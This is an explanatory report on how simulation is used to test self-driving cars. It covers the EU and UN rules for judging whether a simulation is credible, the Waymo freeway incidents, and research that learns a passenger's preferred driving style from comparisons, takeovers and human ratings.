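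Waymo's simulator is most useful for testing events that no car has recorded. Its demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant and a broken-down truck blocking the road. Without such a tool, a developer would have to build each scene by hand or wait for it to happen. But Waymo supports its claims of realism with videos rather than measured comparisons to real drives.

A simulated scene can look convincing but still reproduce sensor errors incorrectly. If no lidar has ever recorded an elephant, nobody can check whether the generated laser reflections are right. The images may also be too clean. Before training OmniDreams, NVIDIA removed clips with unreliable sensor data or visual flaws such as colour fringes. This makes sense for generating good video, but a system trained on few flawed images may produce few of them, even though real cameras will still have the flaws. Researchers could check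 for such problems by keeping all recordings of an unusual object out of the training data, generating that object, and comparing how the driving software responds to the generated and recorded versions.

Generated scenes don't show how often situations occur in real driving. NVIDIA thinned out repetitive clips, such as straight highway driving, and gave more weight to rare weather and construction zones. Engineers can also request something unusual, such as an elephant, in every test. This helps them find failures, which are worth investigating however rare the scene. But to turn failures into a crash rate, as importance sampling does, the tester needs to know how common each situation is on real roads.

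A developer can simulate a situation without its cars being able to handle it. One of Waymo's February demonstrations shows a simulated cul-de-sac flooded, with furniture floating in the water. In May, according to CBS News, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. Neither account covers whether the software had been tested in simulated floods, or how it performed if it had, so they don't show that the simulator's results were wrong.

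### The closed freeway

Waymo's trouble on freeways came from a kind of situation that the company had already thought of. When its freeway service launched in November 2025, Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, was already pointing out that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

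*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) notes that Waymo's June recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones. Despite the corrections that followed, three Waymo cars drove into a closure on Route 101 on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

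California's ban followed on November 11. Waymo suspended freeway rides the same day in all five areas where it offered them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

These accounts describe what happened on the road, not the earlier tests, so they don't establish the cause. The software may have passed in simulated closures that were easier to recognise than real ones, which would be false confidence. The tests may have included closures, but none with this arrangement of cones and signs. Or a simulator may have shown the failure and someone mistook it for a false alarm.

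A developer can foresee a category of situation without covering every case in it. A "construction zone" can be anything from one cone to a closed carriageway. The corrections made after the spring incidents may have worked better for the closures the cars had already encountered than for the one they encountered in November.

Engineers can now rebuild the Route 101 closure in a simulator and vary the cones, light and traffic. If they use those variations to develop the next fix, they will need different closures to test it. Waymo may encounter some on the road, since Kelety reports that it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

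## What regulators ask before accepting a simulated test

A developer can rebuild a closed freeway in a simulator and find that the corrected software now stops in time. In Europe, the developer then has to convince an approval authority that the simulated stop is evidence of how the real car would behave. The authority can't rerun every test or judge the simulator from the results alone, so it looks for credibility, meaning documented grounds for relying on a simulation for one stated use.

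A simulator can have high fidelity or give valid results without being credible. If it predicts braking distances perfectly but nobody has compared its predictions with real braking, the authority has no reason to accept its results. Credibility also depends on what the simulator is used for. A crude simulator that draws vehicles as plain boxes can be credible for checking that the planner never chooses a path through a parked van, but not for checking whether the cameras see the van. The people involved matter too, because an engineer who doesn't know that nobody checked the simulator in rain may use it to approve a car for wet roads.

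### The European scheme

In its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, the European Commission lists five properties for judging a simulation's credibility. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the lane change past a stopped vehicle.

| Property | General question | Question for the lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the simulation do, and what are the risks of using it? | Can it represent a van closing in from behind, and what follows if it gets the van wrong? |
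| Accuracy | How well does it reproduce real data? | Does the simulated car take the same path as the real one did on a track? |
| Correctness | Are its data and algorithms sound? | Does the path stay the same if the computer calculates it in smaller steps? |
| Usability | What training and experience do its users need? | Does the engineer know which tyres the model represents? |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit this driving system and the conditions it will meet? | If the car will use motorways, does the simulation cover motorway speeds? |

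The maker has to support its answers with evidence on five factors: how it manages the simulation and its versions, how experienced its team is, what the simulation assumes and leaves out, where the data come from, and how the maker checked the results and estimated their uncertainty. The maker puts all of this in a "simulation handbook". It must keep every version that produced evidence for the approval and be able to trace each result to its version. If the simulation involves chance, the maker must be able to repeat any run exactly.

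The scheme is less strict about how accurate a simulation has to be. The maker sets and justifies its own tolerance. The authority must assess the handbook and may run physical tests to check the simulation. One awkwardly worded clause seems to stop the authority from overruling the maker's judgement of its own team's expertise. The authority could therefore miss a poor simulator if the handbook is persuasive. The main safeguard is a separate rule that forbids an authority from approving a car on simulation alone.

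*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) gives makers and authorities voluntary guidance on the credibility scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) amended the regulation in March but left the scheme unchanged. It mainly added rules for cars that park themselves. For those cars only, it also began to lift the limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type.

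### Taking the lane change through the scheme

Suppose a maker wants to use simulation to show that its car can pass a stopped vehicle without endangering a van coming up behind. (The steps below come from the regulation, but the figures are invented.)

The maker first has to state what it is testing. "Safe lane changes" is too vague, but "the gap to the van never falls below ten metres" is specific enough. The maker then considers how much harm a wrong result could cause and how much the approval depends on that result. An error in this test could kill someone, so the simulation needs a full assessment. A tool that only draws graphs of the results might not need any assessment.

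Next, the maker verifies the simulation, which means checking that the program does its calculations correctly, whether or not they describe a real car. Engineers look for coding mistakes, estimate rounding errors and search for inputs that make the simulated car behave absurdly.

They also change the inputs slightly to find out which ones affect the result most. Suppose the van is closing at 30 km/h. Reducing the tyres' grip by 10% changes the smallest gap by 20 centimetres, while making the van driver brake half a second later changes it by about four metres. The maker can use a rough model of the tyres but needs an accurate model of the driver.

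To validate a simulation, the maker has to compare it with runs of a real car. The regulation lets the maker choose the runs, as long as they cover as much as possible of the conditions for which it will use the simulation. The maker could use the lane-change tests that the authority has to carry out or watch anyway. In some, a vehicle such as a motorcycle approaches from behind. In others, a vehicle alongside blocks the lane change, or another driver starts moving into the same space. The maker can repeat each test in the simulator and compare how often the sensors detected the other vehicle, how both vehicles moved and when the car began to brake.

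A careful maker would tune the simulation on some runs and validate it on others, because a simulation that engineers have adjusted to fit a run will naturally match that run. The scheme requires a record of the tuning but doesn't explicitly require separate runs.

Suppose the smallest gap in the simulator is within 1.5 metres of the smallest gap on the track in 95% of runs. The maker has to allow for this uncertainty, so if the required gap is ten metres, it might accept a simulated lane change only if the gap is at least 11.5 metres.

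The assessment ends by defining what the regulation calls an envelope, the limits within which the maker may use the simulation as evidence. For this maker, it might look like this:

| | Inside the envelope | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 60 to 100 km/h | 120 km/h |
| Road surface | Dry asphalt | Wet or icy |
| Sideways acceleration | Up to 3 m/s² | An emergency swerve |
| Vehicle behind | A van or motorcycle at a steady speed | A driver who speeds up to close the gap |

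The last row is the most troublesome because the person driving the van on a test track is following instructions. The runs can show that the car detects a van and waits for it, but not how quickly an ordinary driver would brake, which affects the result more than the tyres do.

### The UN rules of June 2026

Similar requirements may soon apply in many more countries. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the forum adopted identical requirements under two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada, has no such arrangement.

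Under both sets of rules, the maker has to present a safety case, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as a documented set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. One claim might be that the car doesn't force vehicles behind it to brake hard. The maker would argue that its tests cover the situations where this could happen, and support the argument with results from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Overall, the car has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

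The maker also needs an audited system for managing safety throughout the life of the driving system, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Its virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria, and it must monitor the cars and report on them once they are on the road. The rules rely on these duties more than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum. Fixed tests are easier to check, but developers can tune a car to pass them. A safety case can cover situations that nobody listed, but only if the assessor can spot gaps in its argument.

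Two weeks before the vote, the drafters added a paragraph on simulation. According to the summary in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), makers must document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the set of tools they use together for a test) and identify its limitations.

London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, whose title is premature, adds detail from the earlier draft. The draft required makers to record their assumptions and estimates of numerical error, and to explain any mismatch between simulated and real results. It set no minimum level of fidelity, but the quality of a simulation was supposed to match the risk involved. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software and would benefit from strict rules.

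The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force as of December 2026. A United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30 gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, which doesn't match the notice.

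The version under the 1998 agreement has been on the UN's register since June 24, but it becomes binding in a country only once that country writes it into its own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American vehicle-safety regulator, explains that each member should start that process or give a written reason why it can't. Inside Global Tech reported in May that the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems. According to UNECE, China told the forum in January that it was preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft.

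Assessors may have to begin without agreed guidance on how to apply the rules. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption, about two months after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect. The gap matters because countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals. If one country's authority accepts a simulation too easily, the car can be sold in the other countries without further checks.

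### Where the real data run out

However good the paperwork, there is a difficulty with using simulation to test rare dangers:

1. A developer can validate a simulation only where there are real results to compare it with.
2. Developers need simulation most where there are no real results, because the events are too rare or too dangerous to stage.
3. So where they need simulation most, they have to rely on extrapolation, the assumption that a model that was right in the cases they checked is also right in the others.

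The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is true of rare dangers but not of everything developers simulate. Developers also simulate thousands of ordinary lane changes to check that an update hasn't broken anything, and these can lie well inside the envelope. Real results on deaths, though, are severely lacking. Ciuffo and colleagues discuss one possible European target of one death in ten million hours of driving. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred cars driving day and night.

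The European scheme relies on extrapolation. Makers must validate the toolchain in enough scenarios to expect it to perform "in the same manner" in other scenarios. But a simulation can be accurate in every scenario the maker has checked and still be wrong in others.

An invented example with two models of a tyre shows how. When a driver turns the wheel, the tyre points slightly away from the direction in which it is moving, and this angle produces the sideways push. In the first model, the push keeps growing with the angle θ, in degrees. In the second, it levels off as the tyre runs out of grip:

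first model: acceleration = 2θ

second model: acceleration = 7 × tanh(2θ / 7)

The function tanh rises almost in a straight line at first and then flattens out, so the second model never exceeds 7 m/s².

| Angle | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 2.0 m/s² | 1.9 m/s² |
| 1.5° | 3.0 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² |
| 4° | 8.0 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |

Suppose the real tyre behaves like the second model. A maker that validates the first model with lane changes of up to 3 m/s² and allows a 10% error will accept it. In an emergency that requires 8 m/s², the simulated car will then swerve around a pedestrian whom the real car would hit. The scheme partly addresses this by suggesting a comparison of different kinds of model to estimate how much the results depend on modelling assumptions. Running both models at 4° would show that they disagree, but not which is right. If the maker had thought only of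 models without a limit on grip, those models might all give similar results.

By validating parts of the simulation separately, the maker can test them in conditions closer to the rare event. It can't stage a near-collision with an unsuspecting van driver, but it can swerve a car at the limit of grip on an empty track, and that test would rule out the first tyre model. It can also park a van at different distances and measure when the sensors detect it. The European scheme allows makers to validate the simulated sensors, vehicle and surroundings separately, the integrated system, or a combination of these.

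However, parts that work separately may not work together. For example, a hard swerve makes the car lean, which tilts the camera just when the software needs to see the van. The simulated behavior of other drivers is even harder to validate. Researchers could put real drivers in a driving simulator and have a car cut in closely, but the drivers would know that nobody could be hurt.

Checking predictions against later events is a better test of the whole simulation. Under the European regulation, makers must report serious crashes without delay and show every year that the cars' record is consistent with the safety assessment made before the cars went on sale. The check works poorly for the rarest events. Suppose the simulator predicts one crash in a million lane changes of a certain kind, the true rate is five in a million, and the fleet makes 100,000 such lane changes a year. The expected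 number of crashes is 0.5 a year, and there is a 61% chance of a year without one.

The maker can check predictions about more frequent events sooner. If the simulator also predicts that the vehicle behind will brake hard once in a thousand of these lane changes, the maker should see about eight cases a month. If there are forty, something in the simulation is wrong. After an incident, the maker can rebuild the scene and run the software the car was using at the time. If the simulated car avoids the mistake the real one made, there is an error in either the simulator or the reconstruction. All these checks come after the cars are on the road, and a simulator that predicts hard braking correctly may still be wrong about crashes.

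The maker can avoid extrapolation by using the simulation as evidence only inside its envelope. This answers the argument but leaves the rare dangers untested. The maker can reduce some of these dangers by restricting the car too, such as by keeping it off wet roads. It can't restrict the van, but it can make the car's safety depend less on how the van's driver reacts.

Suppose the car moves over only when the van is at least 50 metres back. The van is closing at 30 km/h, and its driver takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes gently, at 2 m/s². The van covers about 21 metres of the gap before braking and 17 while braking, which leaves about 12. The maker therefore no longer needs to know whether drivers usually take one second or two to react. However, the car waits longer behind the stopped vehicle, and a preference study would have to measure how much passengers mind that.

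### The same questions for a preference study

No authority assesses the credibility of a study that asks people in a simulator which lane change they prefer, but the five properties are still a good guide to the evidence such a study would need.

To establish the simulator's capability, researchers would have to list the differences between rides that it can convey. A fixed-base simulator, for example, can't convey the sideways push of a lane change. Researchers should also say what an error would lead to, such as a car that changes lanes too briskly for its owner.

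To measure accuracy, researchers would compare each passenger's choices in the simulator with the same person's choices in a real car. Some disagreement is normal because people don't always repeat their own choices, so the researchers should have everyone choose twice in the real car. If 80% of simulator choices match those in the car, that is nearly as good as possible when people repeat their choices in the car 85% of the time, but poor when they repeat them 98% of the time.

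To check correctness, engineers would measure whether the platform makes the movements that the software records. They would also test the learning software on a program that chooses according to known preferences. Usability depends on the staff as much as the equipment. An experimenter who hints at the expected answer can spoil a study even in an excellent simulator, so the records should include the instructions participants heard and how the people who gave them were trained.

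Whether a study is fit for purpose depends on how the car maker will use the results. A study of students with time to spare may be good enough for deciding which of two lane changes feels smoother, but not for setting how long a commuter's car should wait for a gap in traffic.

A preference study would need an envelope too. It might cover lane changes with peak accelerations between 0.5 and 2.5 m/s², on dry roads, with plenty of room behind the car. It would have to exclude conditions in which passengers could get hurt, because researchers can't collect real choices in them. Once the cars were on sale, the maker could check the study's predictions by counting how many owners changed the setting.

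The European scheme does not require any of this. It applies to simulations used to help show that a driving system is safe, and it mentions driving simulators for people only in its definitions. UN Regulation No. 171, on driver-assistance systems, has a similar annex on credibility, which also concerns virtual tools for validating the system. The new UN rules do cover the safety of interactions between people and the car, so a maker that used a driving simulator to show that passengers can find and use the stop button might have to show that the simulator is credible. It would not have to do so if it used the simulator only to choose a comfortable lane change.

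## Joining learning algorithms to simulators

Software that learns a driving style from a passenger's choices between drives treats the passenger as a source of data. Passengers can also show the car what they mean, exaggerate to make a point or grab the wheel, and the car can ask questions when the answers would help. Researchers have modeled this exchange mathematically, and with simulators they can easily create situations in which to try the model.

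### A game with one shared goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the model, which most later papers call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a fixed quantity, θ. The person knows θ from the start, while the machine has only a probability for each possible value. At each step, both see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did.

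Because the person and the machine share a reward, the machine doesn't need a separate incentive to ask questions. A question is worth asking whenever the answer is expected to increase later rewards by more than the reward lost by asking. The person also gains by showing the machine something useful.

In the lane change past the stopped vehicle, θ is the weight w that the passenger puts on sideways acceleration. Suppose, as before, that w is equally likely to be 1.0 or 0.4, and that the brisk lane change saves 60 seconds:

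| Passenger | Value of brisk | Value of gentle |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| w = 0.4 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Average | −0.25 | −0.35 |

With no further information, the car should change lanes briskly, for an average value of −0.25. Using the right weight for each passenger would raise the average to 0, so an answer is worth 0.25 per lane change. If the annoyance of a question subtracts 0.3, the car should ask only if there will be two or more lane changes.

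Showing the car how to drive works in a similar way. Suppose the passenger drives the first lane change and the car does the rest. This first time, waiting for the large gap would take 120 seconds, so both kinds of passenger would rather go briskly (for w = 1.0, going briskly is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth −0.5). If they do, the car learns nothing and goes on to drive both of them briskly. A passenger with a weight of 1.0 does better to wait the two minutes. Waiting makes the first lane change worth 1.0 less, but the car can then infer the passenger's weight and make each later lane change worth 0.5 more, so two later lane changes make up the loss.

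Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an example about office supplies to prove that a person can do better by acting differently when a robot is learning from them than they would alone. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Someone who values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49 would make two staples if nobody were watching. But after seeing two staples, the robot would make 90 more, worth 45.9 to this person, when the mixed batch is worth 50. So the person makes one of each. In a further test with 500 randomly chosen goals and a program in place of the person, the robot estimated the goals better from routes chosen to teach it than from routes chosen only to achieve the goal.

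Software that learns from recordings will overestimate how much the passenger minds acceleration if it treats the two-minute wait as an ordinary choice. The problem may be worse in a simulator, where participants lose little by waiting and so can easily exaggerate.

The model also assumes that the passenger knows their own weight from the start and that it never changes, which fits badly with the evidence that people often construct preferences while answering questions. The best solution also requires both players to agree beforehand on what each signal means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming a person in this way is infeasible, though they think the solutions could help train people as teachers.

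Even with a perfectly cooperative person, the games are hard to solve. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person acts perfectly rationally. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled from games with about ten possible goals to one with about 10⁴⁰⁰. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, report that exact solutions are still infeasible in general. They found a class of games in which one well-chosen action reveals the goal, and tested their method on a block-building task. Traffic is harder than block-building because other drivers have their own goals and aren't trying to teach the car anything.

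### Taking the wheel

A simple way to show a car what it should have done is to take over. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) had a person watch a car learn to drive in a simulator called MetaDrive. The screen showed where the car would be over the next second if it repeated its current action. When that path led to a crash, the person took over with a game controller. The method trained the car to copy the correction. It also treated the correction as better than the car's own action at the next four predicted positions, so the car learned from a single takeover about dangers it never reached.

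After 10,000 training steps, which took 12 minutes, the car completed 76% of its test drives without help. The best rival method completed 46% and the person 95%. The person had controlled the car for 29% of the training. Software that only copied 20,000 steps of the person's driving completed none of the test drives, which is good evidence that the car learns more from corrections than from recordings. When each correction was assumed to apply to later predicted positions too, success peaked at four positions and then fell, since the right correction now may be wrong a moment later.

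Cai and colleagues tested only in simulation and assumed that the person always knows the right correction. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) reports a test of a related method on a real vehicle. Takeovers fell as the car learned, then rose at about 50,000 steps, when the researchers added pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps, takeovers had stopped and the car completed its route alone.

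A small amount of human help may be worse than none. In *Learning from Human Driving* (2026), a driving model that received at most 1,500 frames of human intervention may have done worse than the model it was meant to improve. The paper attributes this to the software having too few examples to predict when a person would step in.

Takeovers on real roads provide plenty of data, but the data is noisy. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 takeovers from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Drivers often took over too late, or when the car's plan had been fine. Over a third of the takeovers in the raw logs concerned navigation, such as a missed turn, which reveals little about driving style. Another third concerned lane changes.

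The researchers therefore generated alternatives to the recorded path for the six seconds before each takeover. Some moved the driver's correction forward by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, and others varied the car's own plans. A scoring network ranked the alternatives, and the best one replaced the recorded path only if it scored clearly higher, which happened about a third of the time. The researchers then retrained the planner on the results.

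| Training | All 587 test scenes | Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None (the car as sold) | 70.9% | 40.8% |
| Copying the takeovers | 75.3% | 38.8% |
| Improved takeovers | 81.6% | 51.0% |

The overall gain is substantial. The last column covers scenes closer to the stopped vehicle, but judging by the percentages, it appears to include only 49 scenes, so the improvement there is five more successes. Copying the drivers produced one fewer success.

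This study used data from real drivers but tested the retrained car in simulation. The researchers rebuilt recorded scenes in which other traffic repeated its original movements and could not react to the car. A drive succeeded if it passed automated checks, mainly for collisions, and the researchers did not ask anyone whether it was pleasant. Drivers take over for comfort as well as safety, but scoring a method on collisions does not reward it for distinguishing between the two.

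In a simulator, people may let the car get much closer to a van before they take over, because the van can't hit them. Software that learned about comfort from those takeovers would then leave smaller gaps than the same people would accept on a road.

### Starting from a good guess

Comparing two driving styles in a real car takes two rides, so it helps to start near the style the passenger prefers. In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025), Theiner, Hirt and colleagues tuned a planner that weighs travel time against five kinds of discomfort: speeding up, braking, sideways acceleration, and abrupt changes in acceleration along and across the road. They had found that learning from a passenger's choices alone became impractical with more than three such weights.

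Their remedy was a "virtual decision-maker", a program that scores each setting of the planner by how closely the resulting lap matches human driving. They told advanced drivers to lap a real 2.4-kilometre track either comfortably or quickly, and built the program from those laps. The program compared settings from across the whole range, and the researchers kept the 243 comparisons with the clearest winners. The learning software started from these but gave them less weight than the passenger's answers, so that the passenger could overrule them.

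In one run, the standard method needed about 60 comparisons, or 120 laps, to find a setting as good as the first one the new method tried. At an average of 60 km/h, those laps would take nearly five hours. The new method also did better in every repeat and proposed fewer extreme drives, which matters when a person has to sit through them.

A second project combined the two kinds of evidence more systematically. In *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026) modelled the passenger's opinion of a setting as a sum:

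passenger's score = cheap score + correction

The software first tried 100 settings in simulation to learn the score that doesn't require a passenger. It then used the passenger's choices to learn the correction to that score. Before the passenger answered any questions, the software had found settings as good as those the standard method reached after 10 to 15 comparisons. This saved 20 to 30 drives, far fewer than the earlier run saved, mostly because the standard method needed fewer comparisons this time.

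In both projects, a program answered the questions in place of a human passenger, preferring whichever lap looked more like one particular driver's. The researchers had a good reason for this, because they needed to know the best setting to measure how far the software was from it. But it probably makes the method look better than it is, because the program's preferences and the starting guess both came from laps of the same track and were bound to be fairly similar. It also equates how people drive with how they want to be driven. If a real passenger prefers a gentler style than any of the recorded laps, the starting guess will be further off and the saving smaller.

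### Scores from trained raters

A developer can also get judgments from people who assess driving for a living. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03% of Waymo's driving, such as a falling scooter or a flock of birds in the road. In each recording, raters find the moment when the car has to make a decision. They then pick three of about a dozen computer-generated paths, including at least one that is good driving.

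Each path starts with ten points. It loses two for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, such as hesitating. Raters can take off more if several faults occur together.

New driving software then gets a score according to how close its planned path is to a rated one. At 40 km/h or more, a path within a metre to the side and four metres along the road after three seconds gets the full rating. (There is a similar check after five seconds, with more room.) Beyond those limits the score falls quickly:

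score = rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here d is the distance from the rated path divided by the distance allowed. A path 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 gets 6.3. The lowest possible score is 4.

This suits situations with several good solutions, where a measure of distance from one human's path can count good driving as an error. The two measures agreed only mildly across 19 programs that outside teams submitted.

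The supplementary material to *WOD-E2E* compares both measures with closed-loop simulation. A simulated car followed the rated paths while other road users reacted to it, and the simulator scored each path on collisions, leaving the road, progress and similar criteria. The raters' scores agreed with the simulator on the best path 82% of the time, and the distance measure agreed 51% of the time. Guessing among the three paths would agree a third of the time, so the distance measure is better than chance but far worse than the raters' scores.

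The raters agreed with the simulator in 82% of cases, but the simulator could be wrong about the road. In the other 18%, the comparison doesn't show whether the raters or the simulator chose better. The raters could also look ahead in the recording to see what everyone else did next, which no car or passenger can do.

The score measures expert opinion of good driving, and none of its five criteria is what the passenger wants. A lane change that peaks at 3.5 m/s² loses no points for sideways acceleration as long as it is safe, legal and prompt. A car that waits for a larger gap may lose a point for hesitating, even if its passenger would rather wait. A developer could use the score to decide which lane changes are good enough to offer, but would still need the passenger's choices to decide between them.

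### People as judges of simulated traffic

Human judgments can also improve the simulator. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2023) describes an early demonstration, TrafficRLHF. A traffic model generated five possible continuations of each of 500 recorded street scenes. People watched the videos and picked the most realistic one, or rejected all five, in which case the real recording counted as the winner. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores how realistic a scene looks, and then adjusted the traffic model to score better on it.

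Before the adjustment, 27% of the simulated vehicles crashed or left the road in a typical ten-second scene. The adjustment cut this to 5%, which is still far higher than on a real street. The vehicles' accelerations also became more like recorded ones in this test, but they became less realistic when the researchers told the model to steer vehicles to set destinations.

Cao and colleagues also report that the traffic came to match human preferences more closely. But they measured this with the same reward model they had trained the traffic to do well on. Asking a different group of people to judge the new scenes would have provided better evidence.

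Even new judges would approve traffic that looks real to them, whether or not it is realistic. Most drivers have seen few crashes, so they may mistake a van that speeds up to close a gap for a simulator error. If judges reject every such scene, the model will stop producing them, and driving software tested in the simulator will never have to cope with them. The simulator would look more realistic but be less useful for finding failures. Developers can guard against this by comparing the adjusted traffic with recordings of real traffic, particularly near misses, instead of relying on how it looks.

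### Platforms with people inside

Researchers who put real people in the simulated traffic don't need a model of how those people behave, at least in small studies. But a steering wheel that pushes back convincingly may need up to 1,000 updates a second, too many to send back and forth between laboratories in different cities. CARLAverse, the open-source system in which drivers, cyclists and pedestrians share a street, therefore has each participant's own computer calculate the forces on their vehicle, while a central server handles the rest of the traffic. Rebling and colleagues contrast this with earlier open systems such as JOAN and DReyeVR, which concentrate on one driver at a time, and CARMEn, which adds pedestrians but calculates all the physics centrally. They leave it to other papers to measure how accurate the separate parts are.

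The mixed-reality simulator MRDRIVE is better suited to studying passengers. In its pilot study, two people sat in the passenger seat of the mock-up while the automated car went through several safety-critical events and, in some rides, explained its behaviour. Ebel and colleagues list a comparison with real driving as future work.

Open platforms make it easier for a second laboratory to repeat a study, but laboratories running the same program may have different equipment. The same lane change will feel different in a moving seat than in an office chair, so every laboratory has to find out how its own set-up distorts people's choices.

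### Correcting a simulator with a few real rides

If a simulator biases people's choices, researchers who collect more of those choices will only become more confident in the wrong answer. They can correct the bias by having the same people make many choices in the simulator and a few in a real car.

In an invented example, forty passengers each make 100 comparisons in a simulator and 15 on a closed track, and half of them start on the track. Each track comparison takes two lane changes of two minutes each, so track time is an hour per passenger and 40 hours in total. For simplicity, every passenger has a true weight of 1.0 and the simulator conveys 40% of the sideways push, though the researchers know neither figure. They set aside five of each passenger's track comparisons for a later test.

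The researchers estimate an average weight of about 0.4 from all the simulated choices and about 1.0 from the 400 remaining real choices. They use the ratio, 0.4, as an estimate of how much of the push the simulator conveys. With this many choices, the ratio should be accurate to within about 0.05. Dividing each passenger's simulated weight by 0.4 then removes the bias. The table shows the 95% range for a typical passenger.

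| Evidence about one passenger | Range for w |
|---|---|
| 100 simulated comparisons, uncorrected | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 10 real comparisons | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| 100 simulated comparisons, corrected | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Both, after correction | 0.6 to 1.4 |

The corrected range is wide because dividing by 0.4 removes the bias but also makes the random error two and a half times as large. A weak push makes the two lane changes feel more alike, so each choice provides less information about the passenger, and no correction can recover the lost information. With these numbers, one real comparison is worth between six and seven simulated ones, so the simulator saves money only if a simulated comparison costs less than about 15% of a real one. Better motion would therefore help even a laboratory that could correct its bias perfectly.

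The researchers can test the correction on the 200 real choices they set aside. Suppose each choice was between the original brisk and gentle lane changes. The uncorrected weights predict that passengers will choose the brisk one, which would be right 38% of the time. Predictions from the combined evidence would be right about 59% of the time. Even someone who knew every passenger's true weight would be right only 62% of the time, because that is how often these passengers choose the gentle lane change.

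A harder test would leave out whole passengers, because a car maker wants to correct the simulator once and then use it for customers who never visit the track. The researchers could estimate the correction from thirty passengers and use it to predict the real choices of the other ten from their simulated choices alone. They should also leave out a type of manoeuvre, since a correction for lane changes may fail for braking in a simulator like Daimler's crosswise one.

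A single correction factor may be too simple in other ways. Some people may rely more on what they see than on what they feel, so the simulator would convey a different share of the push to each person. Waiting needs its own correction, so the real rides have to include real waits, preferably with riders who have somewhere to go. The correction term in Theiner and colleagues' sum is more flexible because it can differ from one setting of the planner to another, but the software needs more real choices to learn it.

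Parts of this design already exist. Talsma and colleagues' conversion factor is a correction of this kind, but for sickness rather than choices. Theiner and colleagues provide mathematics that could link simulated choices to real ones, and they cite earlier projects that tuned vehicle controllers with both simulated and real measurements. Those projects could measure performance directly, whereas researchers working with passengers have only the passengers' choices to learn from. They would also have to re-estimate the correction whenever they changed the simulator's motion, its picture or the way they recruited people.
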